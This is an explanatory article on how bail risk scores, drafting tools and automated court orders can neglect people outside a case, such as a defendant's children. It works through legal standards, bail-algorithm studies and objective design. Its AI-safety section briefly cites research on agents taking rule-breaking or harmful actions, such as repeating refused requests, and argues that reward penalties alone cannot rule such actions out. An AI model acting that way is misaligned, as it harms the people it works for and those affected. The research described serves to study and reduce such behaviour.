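# How automated court decisions affect people outside the case

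## Who is outside a court case, and what do automated court tools decide?

Courts in many countries use software to help make and carry out decisions. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Others suggest a sentence, draft part of a ruling, or carry out an order, for instance by freezing a bank account. The resulting decisions can affect people on neither side of the case, such as a defendant's children or the co-owner of the frozen account. Whether the software accounts for them depends partly on how it is built and partly on the law, which requires judges to weigh some outsiders' interests and disregard others.

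### Parties and non-parties

A party is a person or body that brings a case or has to answer it, and has a right to be heard in it. A third party, or non-party, is a person the decision affects who is neither a party to the case nor represented in it.

In a hypothetical bail hearing, a woman is in custody on a charge of illegally possessing a gun, with which she allegedly threatened a neighbour. She has two children, aged four and nine, and shares a rented flat with her sister. A judge has to decide whether to grant her pretrial release, which would let her stay out of jail until her trial, and on what conditions. The parties are the government and the woman. If the case is in a US federal court, the United States Code's bail chapter, *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), lets the government's attorney ask for her detention and gives her the right to a lawyer, to testify,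 to present witnesses and to cross-examine those who appear. The provision on the hearing gives nobody else a right to speak, although a separate federal law lets crime victims ask to be heard.

The children are the most obvious outsiders. If their mother goes to jail, they lose their carer, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. Her lawyer can bring them up, and often will, but the lawyer represents her. If the nine-year-old is afraid of her, nobody in the courtroom has the job of telling the judge. Release could also separate the mother from her children, because under the Maine Legislature's *Standards for release for crime bailable as of right preconviction*, a judge may order a released defendant to avoid contact with members of the defendant's own household.

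The neighbour is also a non-party, because the government, not the alleged victim, brings the charge in a criminal case. A prosecutor who argues for detention may well protect the neighbour, but the prosecutor represents the state. Possible future victims, whom nobody can yet identify, are non-parties too.

The sister may owe the whole rent if the woman is jailed. People who co-own property with a defendant face a similar risk. A federal judge can make release depend on an agreement to forfeit property if the defendant fails to appear. The defendant must then show who owns the property and what other claims exist on it, so that the court can determine what the pledge is worth. A relative who owns half the house may appear in the paperwork even though no one has asked how losing it would affect them.

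The largest and least defined group is the people affected by precedent. If an appeal court decides how judges should interpret a phrase in the bail law, that interpretation also applies to later defendants in its jurisdiction and affects their families.

### Why courts handle side effects badly

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a general account of why courts find it hard to deal with such people. He defined adjudication by how affected people take part in it. An institution guarantees them the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must listen. He therefore considered a task a bad fit for courts if the people it affects cannot meaningfully take part in this way.

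Fuller called the tasks that fail "polycentric", or many-centred, a concept he derived from Michael Polanyi's book *The Logic of Liberty*. He compared them to a spider web. A pull on one strand changes the tension at every crossing, and a pull twice as hard produces a different pattern of tensions, especially if a weak strand snaps. One of his examples is a court that sets all wages and prices. A higher price for aluminium changes demand for dozens of other materials, and each change has further consequences. The number of people affected is part of the difficulty, but Fuller thought a more basic problem was that a rise of three cents and a rise of four cents could affect different sets of people. The court therefore cannot list the "parties affected" until it knows roughly what it will order.

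The bail hearing has a little of this. Jail would shift the burden to whoever takes in the children. With a night curfew, an employer might lose a worker and the sister might lose the woman's share of the rent. An order to stay away from the building, to protect the neighbour, would send the woman to another relative's sofa. Each order affects different people outside the case, and the judge has perhaps a few minutes to decide.

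Fuller called this a matter of degree and said almost every case has hidden polycentric elements. His most relevant example for software is about a railway. Someone injured at a level crossing sues, and the court holds that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass there. The crossing is no different from the others on the line. Building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than would die if the railway relied on warning signs. If so, the court has made a poor safety policy for the whole line while believing it was only settling the rights of two parties, and the workers who would do the blasting had no part in the case.

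A court tool is more like a policy than a single lawsuit. Whoever chooses what a risk program predicts, and where "high risk" begins, makes a decision that affects every defendant the program assesses and their households. No party argues that choice at a hearing. Fuller saw two suitable ways to handle strongly polycentric problems, managerial direction and contract, and designing a tool is a kind of managerial direction. That may suit the problem better than litigation does, provided the manager considers all the connected effects. Fuller also thought courts could deal with some unforeseen effects by reinterpreting precedents as new cases exposed them. Software doesn't adjust in this way unless someone is responsible for revising it.

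Fuller first circulated *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) at Harvard Law School in 1957, and its analysis became influential in England and North America, according to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994). The analysis explains why courts find it hard to hear outsiders, but it does not establish that a court may ignore them when a single question would reveal that they exist, as with two children in one flat.

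### Four kinds of tool

In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Sir Robert Buckland, a British politician who has sat as a part-time judge, distinguishes administrative software, tools that help a judge decide, and full automation. He found that most, if not all, of the AI then used in judicial decisions helped judges decide, but he was writing before the current generation of language models. He concedes that even software that only allocates cases can influence results by sending a file to one judge rather than another. Giulia Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, goes further and calls a strict separation of administrative and decisional uses close to impossible. The point at which a human last looks at the individual file is what matters for people outside the case.

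A **risk score** is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to do, or to suffer, a specified harm. The best-known program is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. Judges may consult such scores when deciding bail, sentence or parole. The score has no legal force of its own, and the judge considers it with the rest of the file before making the order. In Maine, for example, judges must consider fifteen listed points about a defendant's history and characteristics, one of which covers the result of an approved domestic violence risk assessment. The decision is formally the judge's, but that doesn't establish how far a judge in a hurry departs from the score.

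**Sentence suggestion tools** propose an order, such as a prison term based on past sentences in similar cases, which the judge can refuse. Turning a 20% chance of a missed court date into a recommendation to detain requires deciding how much risk justifies how much hardship, and for whom. The judge makes that decision when a tool gives only a score, but a tool that proposes an order applies a decision its designers made in advance. A bill in the 2025–2026 session of the New York Legislature would bring this kind of tool to the pretrial stage by requiring its risk instrument to recommend detention, bail or release, and to name the non-monetary conditions to impose.

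**Drafting tools** are mostly language models that summarise the law or the case file and write passages of a ruling. Gentile reports that a British judge used ChatGPT for legal summaries that went into a judgment and called it "jolly useful". Gentile also reports that a Colombian judge included the exchanges with ChatGPT in a January 2023 ruling on a child's right to health. The judge signs the text and is responsible for it, but a draft includes only some of the facts, and it is harder to notice that a fluent draft has left someone out than to correct an error in it. Researchers can test whether AI-drafted rulings do leave people out.

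**Automatic orders.** Some software issues or executes an order once set conditions are met. People write the rule and may review a case if someone complains, but otherwise nobody has to look at it. Such software is best suited to small, repetitive disputes. China has used "smart courts" for small civil claims since 2019. Gentile describes them as relying on algorithmic decision-making but doesn't specify how much a judge reviews. Buckland suggests that an algorithm could handle thousands of formulaic matters in England and Wales, where guilty pleas, simple traffic offences and money claims already go through digital channels. If such a system froze every account that bears a debtor's name, a spouse who held one jointly would lose access to the money without any official having decided that they should.

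### Interests a court must weigh, must ignore, or may weigh

Many such omissions are not legal errors. In a 2020 judgment on the planned third runway at Heathrow Airport, the UK Supreme Court restated three categories of consideration: those a statute expressly or implicitly requires the decision-maker to take into account, those it rules out, and those it leaves to the decision-maker's judgement. Leaving something out makes a decision unlawful only if the statute required it to be considered, or if it was so obviously material that no rational decision-maker could have ignored it. An omission is not unlawful merely because many people, including the reviewing court, would have considered the missing factor. Decision-makers also do not have to work through every conceivable factor and consciously reject the ones they leave out.

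The judges were describing how courts review ministers and other public authorities, so the scheme applies to a court's own rulings only by analogy. It fits bail statutes well enough, and the woman with the gun charge could fall under any of the headings, depending on her position and whose interest was at stake.

In Maine, the children fall under the first. A judge setting bail must consider available information on whether the defendant is the person primarily responsible for someone else's care. It would be a legal error for a judge who knows about the children to leave them out of consideration, rely on a score for missed court dates that has no entry for them, and order conditions the mother cannot meet. But the duty is modest. The statute doesn't say how much weight caregiving should get, and it lists caregiving among the defendant's own characteristics, so one could argue that it matters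 mainly as a sign that a parent will stay in town.

Federal law does not mention the children's welfare. A federal judge must consider "family ties", but only as a trait of the defendant that bears on whether she will return to court and whether others will be safe. A judge who reasons that a mother of two is unlikely to flee has dealt with the point. The judge may also ask who will look after her children if she is detained on other grounds, but failing to ask is ordinarily not an error. By contrast, the judge must consider danger to the neighbour, because federal law requires weighing the danger that release would pose to "any person or the community". If the score predicts only missed court dates, the judge has to assess that danger another way.

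New York judges may not detain a defendant to keep neighbours or the wider community safe. The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, directs the court to consider the risk of flight and the control needed to "reasonably assure the principal's return to court". The court must also explain its choice on the record or in writing, according to New York Courts' *Reasons for Securing Order*, so a judge cannot easily detain someone for an unstated reason. Jeffrey Zimmerman's *‘A Confusing Mess’* (2023), an edited version of a Bronx judge's opinion on a man who allegedly fired at three others, explains that judges must consider a defendant's past use of guns and any serious harm in the present charge, but only as signs that the defendant may not return. New York still barred detention for community safety in October 2026, although federal courts and nearly all other states allow it,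 according to WXXI News' *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race* (2026).

So a New York judge who releases the woman without weighing the neighbour's safety for its own sake has followed the law, but the neighbour may still get hurt. Among people released in the state on their own recognizance or on non-monetary conditions between 2021 and 2025, police rearrested about 2% for a violent felony while the first case was pending, according to court figures cited by WXXI News. Defenders of the rule reply that a charge is not proof of guilt, and that bail exists to bring people back to court.

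The rule also affects which tools are useful to a judge. A program that scored danger to neighbours would help a federal judge apply the statute, but it would give a New York judge a reason the judge may not act on. The pending New York bill would have its instrument assess "a safety risk" alongside the risk of flight.

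## How can a tool meet its objective and still neglect people outside the case?

A tool's objective is the quantity that its builders designed it to predict, raise or lower, such as the number of missed court dates. A decision's side effects are the consequences that the objective does not measure. A tool can do well on its objective and still recommend an order that is worse than another once side effects are counted. The case of the mother with the gun charge can illustrate this, with invented figures.

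### One prediction, three answers

Suppose a tool gives the mother a 0.3 chance of missing court. The tool is calibrated, so about 30 of every 100 defendants with that score miss court. If a missed date costs 10, releasing her has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Jailing her costs 2.5, which covers the cell and her own lost freedom and wages. A tool that compares these two figures will recommend detention.

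Neither figure includes harm to the children. If losing their carer adds a total harm of 1, the figure for detention rises to 3.5 and release becomes the better choice. Now suppose the nine-year-old has good reason to be afraid of her, and release would expose the child to a danger with an expected harm of 1. The figure for release then rises to 4, and detention is better again.

| What the court counts | Cost of release | Cost of detention | Better choice |
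|---|---|---|---|
| The missed date, the cell and the mother's own losses | 3 | 2.5 | Detention |
| The same, plus the children's loss of their carer | 3 | 3.5 | Release |
| The same, plus the danger to the nine-year-old | 4 | 3.5 | Detention |

The prediction of 0.3 was right each time, but the level of risk at which detention becomes worthwhile changed. Let p be the chance of a missed date, c the harm that detention does to outsiders, and d the harm that release does to them. Release is the better choice when 10p + d is less than 2.5 + c, so the threshold for p is (2.5 + c − d) / 10. It is 0.25 if nobody counts the outsiders, 0.35 if the children's loss is counted, and 0.25 again if the danger is counted as well. Counting the children's loss matters for defendants who score between 0.25 and 0.35, but not for one who scores 0.05 or 0.8. A tool that better distinguished high-risk from low-risk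 defendants might put fewer people in that range, but it would not change the threshold.

A tool can also reach the best decision by luck. Ignoring both of the outsiders' interests leads to the same recommendation as counting both, because the two omissions cancel out. A good result in one case is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the household.

Real tools separate the prediction from the threshold in much the same way. Builders choose an outcome to predict, usually guided by state law, according to *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021). Most tools then use thresholds to turn the prediction into a recommendation, and the builders sometimes set these thresholds alone. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "omitted payoff bias" for rating a tool above a judge based on one outcome when the judge also cares about others.

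### Where an interest can drop out

The interests of people outside the case can be missing from the tool's objective, its data, the actions it can take, or the feedback used to correct it. Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the others.

In the simplest version of the bail example, the objective leaves out the children. Nobody assigned a value to their loss, so the calculation treats jailing a parent like jailing someone who lives alone. Convenience can explain such omissions. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that designers sometimes pick a measure of error because it is easy to compute with. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an example from medicine. When hospitals began to allocate donor organs by algorithm, utilitarian aims such as maximising the years of life gained took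 priority over other values, apparently without much public debate.

Putting the children into the objective helps only if the data show that they exist. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that most justice tools use the charge, the criminal record and age, and that some add sex, employment or length of residence. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, show how much such records can leave out. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated a set of simple decision trees that fitted the decisions about equally well, then picked out the cases that every tree got wrong, about 18% of the total. They read the files for 100 of these cases and traced every wrong prediction to a form error, a record from another county, or a detail that the magistrate knew and the database lacked.

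Manchanda and colleagues describe two cases with the same recorded offence, a family assault. In one, a man allegedly slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. In the other, a man allegedly punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old baby. The magistrate released only the first man on a personal bond because the second alleged assault was more severe, but the structured data didn't record severity. The researchers removed the unexplained cases before measuring how well simple rules describe each magistrate, which is reasonable in a study of judicial habits. A developer who cleaned training data in the same way could discard hearings in which an unrecorded fact about a family decided the result. The study doesn't count how many of the missing details concerned relatives.

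Better data doesn't change a tool's objective. If a developer adds the number of children a defendant has to a model that predicts missed court dates, the model will use that number only to improve its predictions, not to account for how the decision affects the children. Federal law treats "family ties" in a similar way.

A tool can also neglect people outside the case because its list of possible decisions leaves out a better one. Whoever sets up an optimisation chooses which decisions it will compare, and Laufer and colleagues count that list among the value choices in optimisation. In the version of the bail case where release endangers the nine-year-old, detention has a total loss of 3.5 and release has 4, so a tool with the full objective and full data would recommend detention. But suppose a court officer could arrange for the sister to take the children, with a small allowance. If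 the arrangement adds 0.2 to the total loss and cuts the children's loss from 1 to 0.3, the total for detention falls from 3.5 to 3. A tool that can only recommend "detain" or "release" will never suggest this arrangement. Sometimes the omission comes from the law, because the court itself lacks the power to make such an arrangement.

Lastly, developers correct a tool by comparing its output with what happened, and people outside the case rarely supply any of that information. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that learns from its drivers but has no explicit way to get feedback from the residents whose streets it fills with cars. Similarly, a court learns about missed hearings and new arrests but may never learn that a child changed schools, and an appeal can't provide that information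 unless a party brings one.

Detention makes the feedback worse. A jailed defendant cannot flee and miss a court date, so the record shows no failure, and nobody can tell whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the selective labels problem. Anyone who checks only the objective would count every detained parent as a success.

### Provider's utility and social utility

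Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in a decision an externality. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how people can defend themselves against optimisation systems, expresses the idea in symbols. Here θ stands for a system's settings, such as the threshold for detention. U(θ) is the provider's utility, or what the system's owner gets out of it. B(θ) is the social utility, or the system's real value to people and their surroundings. The owner doesn't know B and works with an estimate, B̂.

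Kulynych and colleagues begin with a generous assumption, that the owner wants both U and B̂ to be high. From all the settings where neither can rise without lowering the other, this owner picks the one with the highest B̂. Call it θ*. An owner who knew the real B would have picked θ°. The externality is the difference in real social utility:

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

If B̂ is the sum of the estimated utilities of everyone the owner knows about, it leaves out anyone the owner has never thought of. A home-rental platform could treat all its guests fairly and still damage housing for the neighbours, who aren't its users. In the example of the mother, the owner's estimate omits the children. If nobody is in danger, that estimate leads to detention, with a real loss of 3.5, when release would have meant a loss of 3, so ΔB is −0.5.

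Under this definition, ΔB measures how far a decision falls short of the best available one, so it can be zero even when the decision badly hurts someone outside the case. If release would endanger the nine-year-old, for example, detention is the best option on the list and ΔB is zero, yet the children still lose 1. It is also unclear who the "provider" is in a court. A vendor wants to sell its product, an administrator may want fewer missed dates and fewer occupied cells, and the judge has to follow a statute.

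A newer treatment turns the externality into part of the calculation. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, distinguish internal stakeholders, who usually set the goals, from external ones, who feel the effects. The quantity to minimise becomes

f(x) = cost to internal stakeholders + γ × harm to outsiders − δ × benefit to outsiders

where γ and δ are positive weights. With the bail figures and no danger to anyone, detention costs 2.5 + γ and release costs 3. The recommendation is to release if γ is above 0.5 and to detain if it is below. Nokhiz and colleagues trace bad outcomes to ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals, and they propose to adjust γ as stakeholders respond. Theirs is a position paper without a trial, and the adjustment needs someone to report the harm. A four-year-old won't.

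### "Side effects" in AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is the main source of the term "side effect" in AI research. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every object that might be in a room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else, so the system may cause serious damage for even a tiny gain on its task.

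A judge deciding bail can act on a tool's recommendation and send someone to jail within minutes. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, which seems too optimistic for bail.

Amodei and colleagues proposed, among other things, penalising change by comparing the world after the system acts with some baseline. They recognised that the baseline is hard to choose. In court, for example, the mother is already in custody when the hearing begins, so her release counts as a change if the baseline is the moment before the hearing, but her detention counts as one if the baseline is the day before her arrest. They also called side effects a proxy for negative externalities, which are what really matter, because nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

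Some later methods still did not consider other people directly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an automatic extra reward for keeping future tasks possible in the same environment. For example, a robot that may have to water flowers tomorrow would be rewarded for not breaking the vase today. In a bail court, this reward would not protect two children from having to leave their school, because none of the court's future tasks depends on whether they stay.

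In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that such methods consider only the system's own future abilities. They add the expected welfare of others, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the system's reward. When the coefficient is zero, the system ignores everyone else. One variant counts only the welfare of whoever would end up worst off, and another reduces the reward for leaving people worse off than they were but doesn't increase it for leaving them better off. They tested the method in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, where simulated workers shared tools and a key. The method needs an estimate of how good each outcome is for the others, which a bail court usually lacks.

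Harm can also come from several systems that are harmless on their own. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) identified this as an open question because earlier work had studied one agent at a time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that together block a corridor people need. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced the harm. A family could face similar combined harm if one program recommended jail for the mother and another froze the account used to pay the rent.

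Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the robots' assigned tasks above side effects. A robot compares side effects only among actions that do nearly as well on its task as the best one, and the designer sets how much loss to tolerate. In the bail example, release is 0.5 worse than detention on the original costs, so the effect on the children could change the decision only if the court accepted a loss of at least 0.5. Designers or human feedback must also supply the monitor's model of the harm.

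Penalties can work when a program can check the harm. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method for AI agents that rewards the outcome and penalises bad steps that a program can verify, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. On one benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model rarely completed those tasks with or without it. On simpler tasks, the agents broke almost no rules and still mostly succeeded. During a bail hearing, however, a program cannot verify what jail will do to a child.

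It is harder for a tool to take account of people who never speak up. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals in the way of their task, because a model's stated preferences can differ from how it uses its resources. Similarly, if a drafting tool produces a statement that children matter, that is little evidence that it takes them into account unless its draft also changes because of them.

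### Is it enough to add a term?

The objective could include the children's loss, but someone would have to choose its weight. Narayanan objects that this choice often falls to the technologists who build the model, and that they have no authority to make it in the public sector. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't state their values in the abstract, and that they learn what they prefer by choosing between concrete policies. Few judges could say whether a child's month in foster care should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, though many could say what they would do in a particular family's case.

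Surveys can provide some numbers for comparing the harm of jail with the harm of crime. Narayanan describes one in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between becoming the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention makes sense only for defendants with an extremely high risk of serious crime. But respondents were considering their own time in jail. Parents may have thought of their children when answering, but the children might answer differently.

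Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that the choice belongs to society as a whole, because it determines who benefits and who is harmed. His example is a self-driving car that protects its passengers by putting pedestrians at risk. He acknowledges that such harms are hard to quantify, especially when they arise through long causal chains. A child's losses after a parent's arrest often arise this way.

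Leaving out a term for people outside the case is still a choice, because it gives their interests zero weight wherever people follow the tool. Leaving the weight to each judge has drawbacks too. In Harris County, magistrates reached the same result as a colleague in similar cases only about 55% of the time, although they agreed with their own earlier decisions about 76% of the time. The study did not measure how they weigh children's interests, but they probably differ on that as well.

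A system can adjust a person's weight instead of fixing it in advance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses a "welfare floor", which raises a person's weight when the system would otherwise harm them too much. The floor would help the children if it covered them, but somebody would first have to include them and estimate their welfare.

The law may also forbid including this term in the score. In New York, a tool that raised its score against release from 3 to 4 to protect the nine-year-old would be recommending detention on an unlawful ground. If the tool shows only a final recommendation, the judge may not notice. If it showed each part of the score separately, the judge could disregard what the statute excludes and see when something the statute requires is missing.

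Two defendants can have the same charge and the same risk score of 0.3, yet one goes home because she has children and the other, who has none, goes to jail. A defender of the term can reply that jailing the parent hurts more people, and that the calculation for the childless defendant hasn't changed. The numbers support this reply, but it may not console someone jailed at a risk of 0.3.

A court could avoid the inequality by using the higher threshold of 0.35 for everyone, but more defendants would then miss court dates. Or it could pay for the children's care, which would help them without giving their mother an advantage over other defendants.

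Overdorf and colleagues argue that ordinary fairness checks can ensure that people are equally subject to an objective without testing whether the objective is just. A tool that jailed parents and non-parents at identical rates could pass such a check even if the effects on children were ignored entirely.

Even a fair and lawful term in the objective can be outweighed by other terms. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that rewards can teach an AI agent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, and cannot remove the forbidden action from the options it weighs. In the bail example, if the mother's chance of missing court were 0.4 and nobody were in danger, the penalty would be 4 for release and 3.5 for detention, so the tool would favour detention and the children would lose again. The alternative is a constraint, which Laufer and colleagues describe as a way to guarantee a minimum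 ethical or social standard. For example, a court could require that nobody jails a sole carer until an official has found someone to look after the children. No score could outweigh that rule. The court would also not have to put a number on the children's loss, though someone would still have to find out that the children exist.

### Accident or intention?

All these repairs depend on the tool's owner wanting them. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended harm, which can arise when designers specify the wrong objective. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly blame "shoddy construction" for problems with justice algorithms, but add that existing rules give builders and buyers weak incentives to do better.

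Overdorf and colleagues reply that talk of accidents hides the possibility that the objective is exactly what the owner wants. A ride-hailing company, for example, may deliberately hold down drivers' pay to raise its profit. Kulynych and colleagues add that an owner may gain by shifting burdens onto others, and they expect more harm in that case than when the owner merely lacks information. A court could be in that position if another agency pays for foster care.

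The two views predict that, once someone points out the harm, an owner who made a mistake would fix it, while an owner who benefits would resist. Narayanan gives examples of both. British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, and he credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for repairs of this kind. But developers and agencies have tended to resist providing explanations and appeals, which require staff and so reduce the savings from automation.

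A court tool can also neglect people outside the case because it follows a statute that leaves them out. A developer who omits danger to the community from a New York bail tool is obeying the law. It is less clear why a statute might never mention a defendant's children. Legislators may have excluded them deliberately or overlooked them, and a developer who copies the statute's list of factors will reproduce the omission either way.

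If the owner won't act, Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the people affected change the system's surroundings themselves. They modelled Leonia, a New Jersey town that Waze drivers used as a shortcut. In the model, Waze began sending cars through town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make selected streets up to 75% slower, Waze wouldn't send cars through until highway traffic slowed to about 19 miles per hour. Unlike a town that controls its own streets, a defendant's children control none of a bail tool's inputs.

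## What did the studies of bail algorithms leave out of their measure of success?

Economists who compared bail algorithms with judges have mostly found that the algorithms do better. The economists measured success mainly by missed court dates and new arrests. The New York data behind the best-known results did not show whether a defendant had children.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. They trained a program on part of the data to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, then tested it on other cases. The program used the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age. In the main New York results, "crime" means failure to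 appear, because state law requires judges to consider only that risk, so the headline fall in crime is a fall in missed court dates.

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided it by using the near-random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient judges. Which judge hears a New York bail case depends mostly on who is working at the time, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants on average.

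The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. If strict judges ranked defendants by risk as the program does, they would first jail the riskiest people whom the most lenient judges release, then work down the list. Only about a third of the extra people jailed by the second most lenient group came from the riskiest part of the range, although all of them could have. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed a further 13% of all defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing a further 6.3%. This result doesn't depend on guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because it only adds detentions to a group whose behaviour after release is on record.

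Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court in which the program decided every case. When the program would release someone a judge had jailed, the researchers estimated the outcome from similar defendants whom judges had released. At the real judges' release rate of 73.6%, the program would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Or it could have kept missed dates at the same level while jailing 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, a 42% reduction.

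The estimated outcomes for jailed defendants could be too optimistic if judges had noticed signs of risk that weren't in the data. As a worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even under that assumption, about 58% of the reduction in missed court dates, or 44% of the reduction in jailing, remained. Unrecorded signs of risk therefore probably don't explain the result. But having a child at home can matter to the decision even if it doesn't affect whether the defendant comes to court.

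### Checks for other aims

Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may care about more than missed court dates, which would bias their comparison. They called this omitted payoff bias. Unlike the usual problem in studies of cause and effect, where a missing factor distorts the estimate because it is related to the outcome, this bias arises when a missing factor affects how good or bad a decision is. They chose bail partly because they expected few such factors. They thought it would be foolish to claim an improvement in sentencing just from predicting reoffending, since judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

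The first check was whether fewer missed court dates would come with more crime. At the judges' release rate, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. This check covers possible victims of new crimes, who are outside the case, but only through total rearrests.

The researchers also checked the racial make-up of the jail population. Members of minority groups made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed and 90.1% of those the program would jail. When the researchers stopped the program from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage on missed court dates.

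The researchers could not run a similar check on jobs or families because the data did not record employment or family status. They acknowledged that some judges may consider these for their own sake, even though the law treats them only as signs of risk. A footnote lists effects on families among the harms of jail, but the researchers gave those effects no value in the simulation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 defendants care for young children, and that judges are reluctant to jail them, so only 50 of the 264 people they jail are carers. A program that doesn't know who is a carer, and finds carers no more or less risky than others, would jail about 79 carers if it jailed 264 people with the aim of reducing missed court dates. It would jail about 46 if it jailed only 154 people with the aim of reducing jailing. The first version would separate more carers from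 children than the judges did, and the second slightly fewer. Nobody can tell from the New York data whether anything like this would happen.

### Can the Philadelphia experiment fill the gap?

As an indirect check, Kleinberg and colleagues used an experiment that began in Philadelphia in 1981 and involved 16 judges and 1,920 cases. Half of the judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predictions of failure, such as rearrest. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges who were already balancing risk against jobs and families correctly would have no use for such guidelines. But the judges who received them made decisions that matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges did. The researchers concluded that judges had not been making the best possible decisions beforehand.

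That is evidence that judges mispredict, but we can't infer much from it about whether they also care about families. A judge who gives weight to a defendant's children still needs to know how likely the defendant is to miss court. In the earlier bail example, a judge who counts the children's loss should release their mother if her risk of missing court is below 0.35. If the judge guesses 0.4 and a guideline then puts the risk at 0.3, the judge will switch from detention to release while giving the children the same weight.

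The comparison also covers all cases together, so judges could follow the guidelines more often overall and still make exceptions for carers. The guidelines were much older than the New York data and did not come from machine learning. The sample was also small, with 16 judges in one city.

A more basic difficulty is that the check concerns what judges want, and a child's loss does not depend on that. If every judge in Philadelphia had ignored children, the experiment would have found no neglected aim, and the children would have been no better off. Kleinberg and colleagues thought the missing family data alone were unlikely to explain their findings, and asked for more data and experiments. This is reasonable for their claim that judges mispredict, but it does not show that their simulated policy would be good for defendants' families.

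### Could other preferences explain the judges' decisions?

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of many judges, who may have had different aims. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could have produced an individual judge's decisions. The test does not assume how much the judge minds a missed court date or an unnecessary detention, and it allows the judge to have useful information that is not in the data.

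The researcher first chooses which recorded characteristics may affect the judge's preferences directly. For example, a judge may want to be more lenient with young people. Every other characteristic may matter only as a sign of risk. Among defendants who are alike in the chosen characteristics, the judge's decisions must then satisfy this condition:

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest possible ceiling on the failure rate in any jailed group

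Researchers can compare groups of defendants who differ in characteristics such as their criminal records. They can estimate the highest failure rate that a jailed group could have had because more lenient judges release some similar defendants. Suppose 40% of the people a judge released from one group missed court, while at most 25% of those the judge jailed from another group would have done so. The judge could have done better by jailing more people from the first group and releasing more from the second, however bad the judge considers a missed court date.

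In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases in the 2008–2013 data. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that between five and eight judges failed, depending on which defendant characteristics they allowed to affect a judge's preferences. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk, and their clearest errors concerned defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, so today's judges may behave differently.

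The result depends on the choice of characteristics. Rambachan proved that if every characteristic may affect a judge's preferences directly, and the judge may have useful private information, the test cannot identify any mistakes. Family circumstances are a particular problem because the data lack them. Rambachan and Ludwig note in a footnote that such circumstances would threaten their finding if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge less willing to jail that defendant.

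The mother in the bail example could be such a defendant. She might miss a hearing because she cannot find anyone to look after her four-year-old, but the child is also a reason not to jail her. A judge who released many parents like her, knowing they might miss hearings, could fail the test even if the judge predicted their risk correctly. This explanation doesn't work if having children makes parents more likely to come to court, and the New York data cannot show whether it does. Passing the test also doesn't mean that a judge considers children, since a judge who consistently ignores them can pass.

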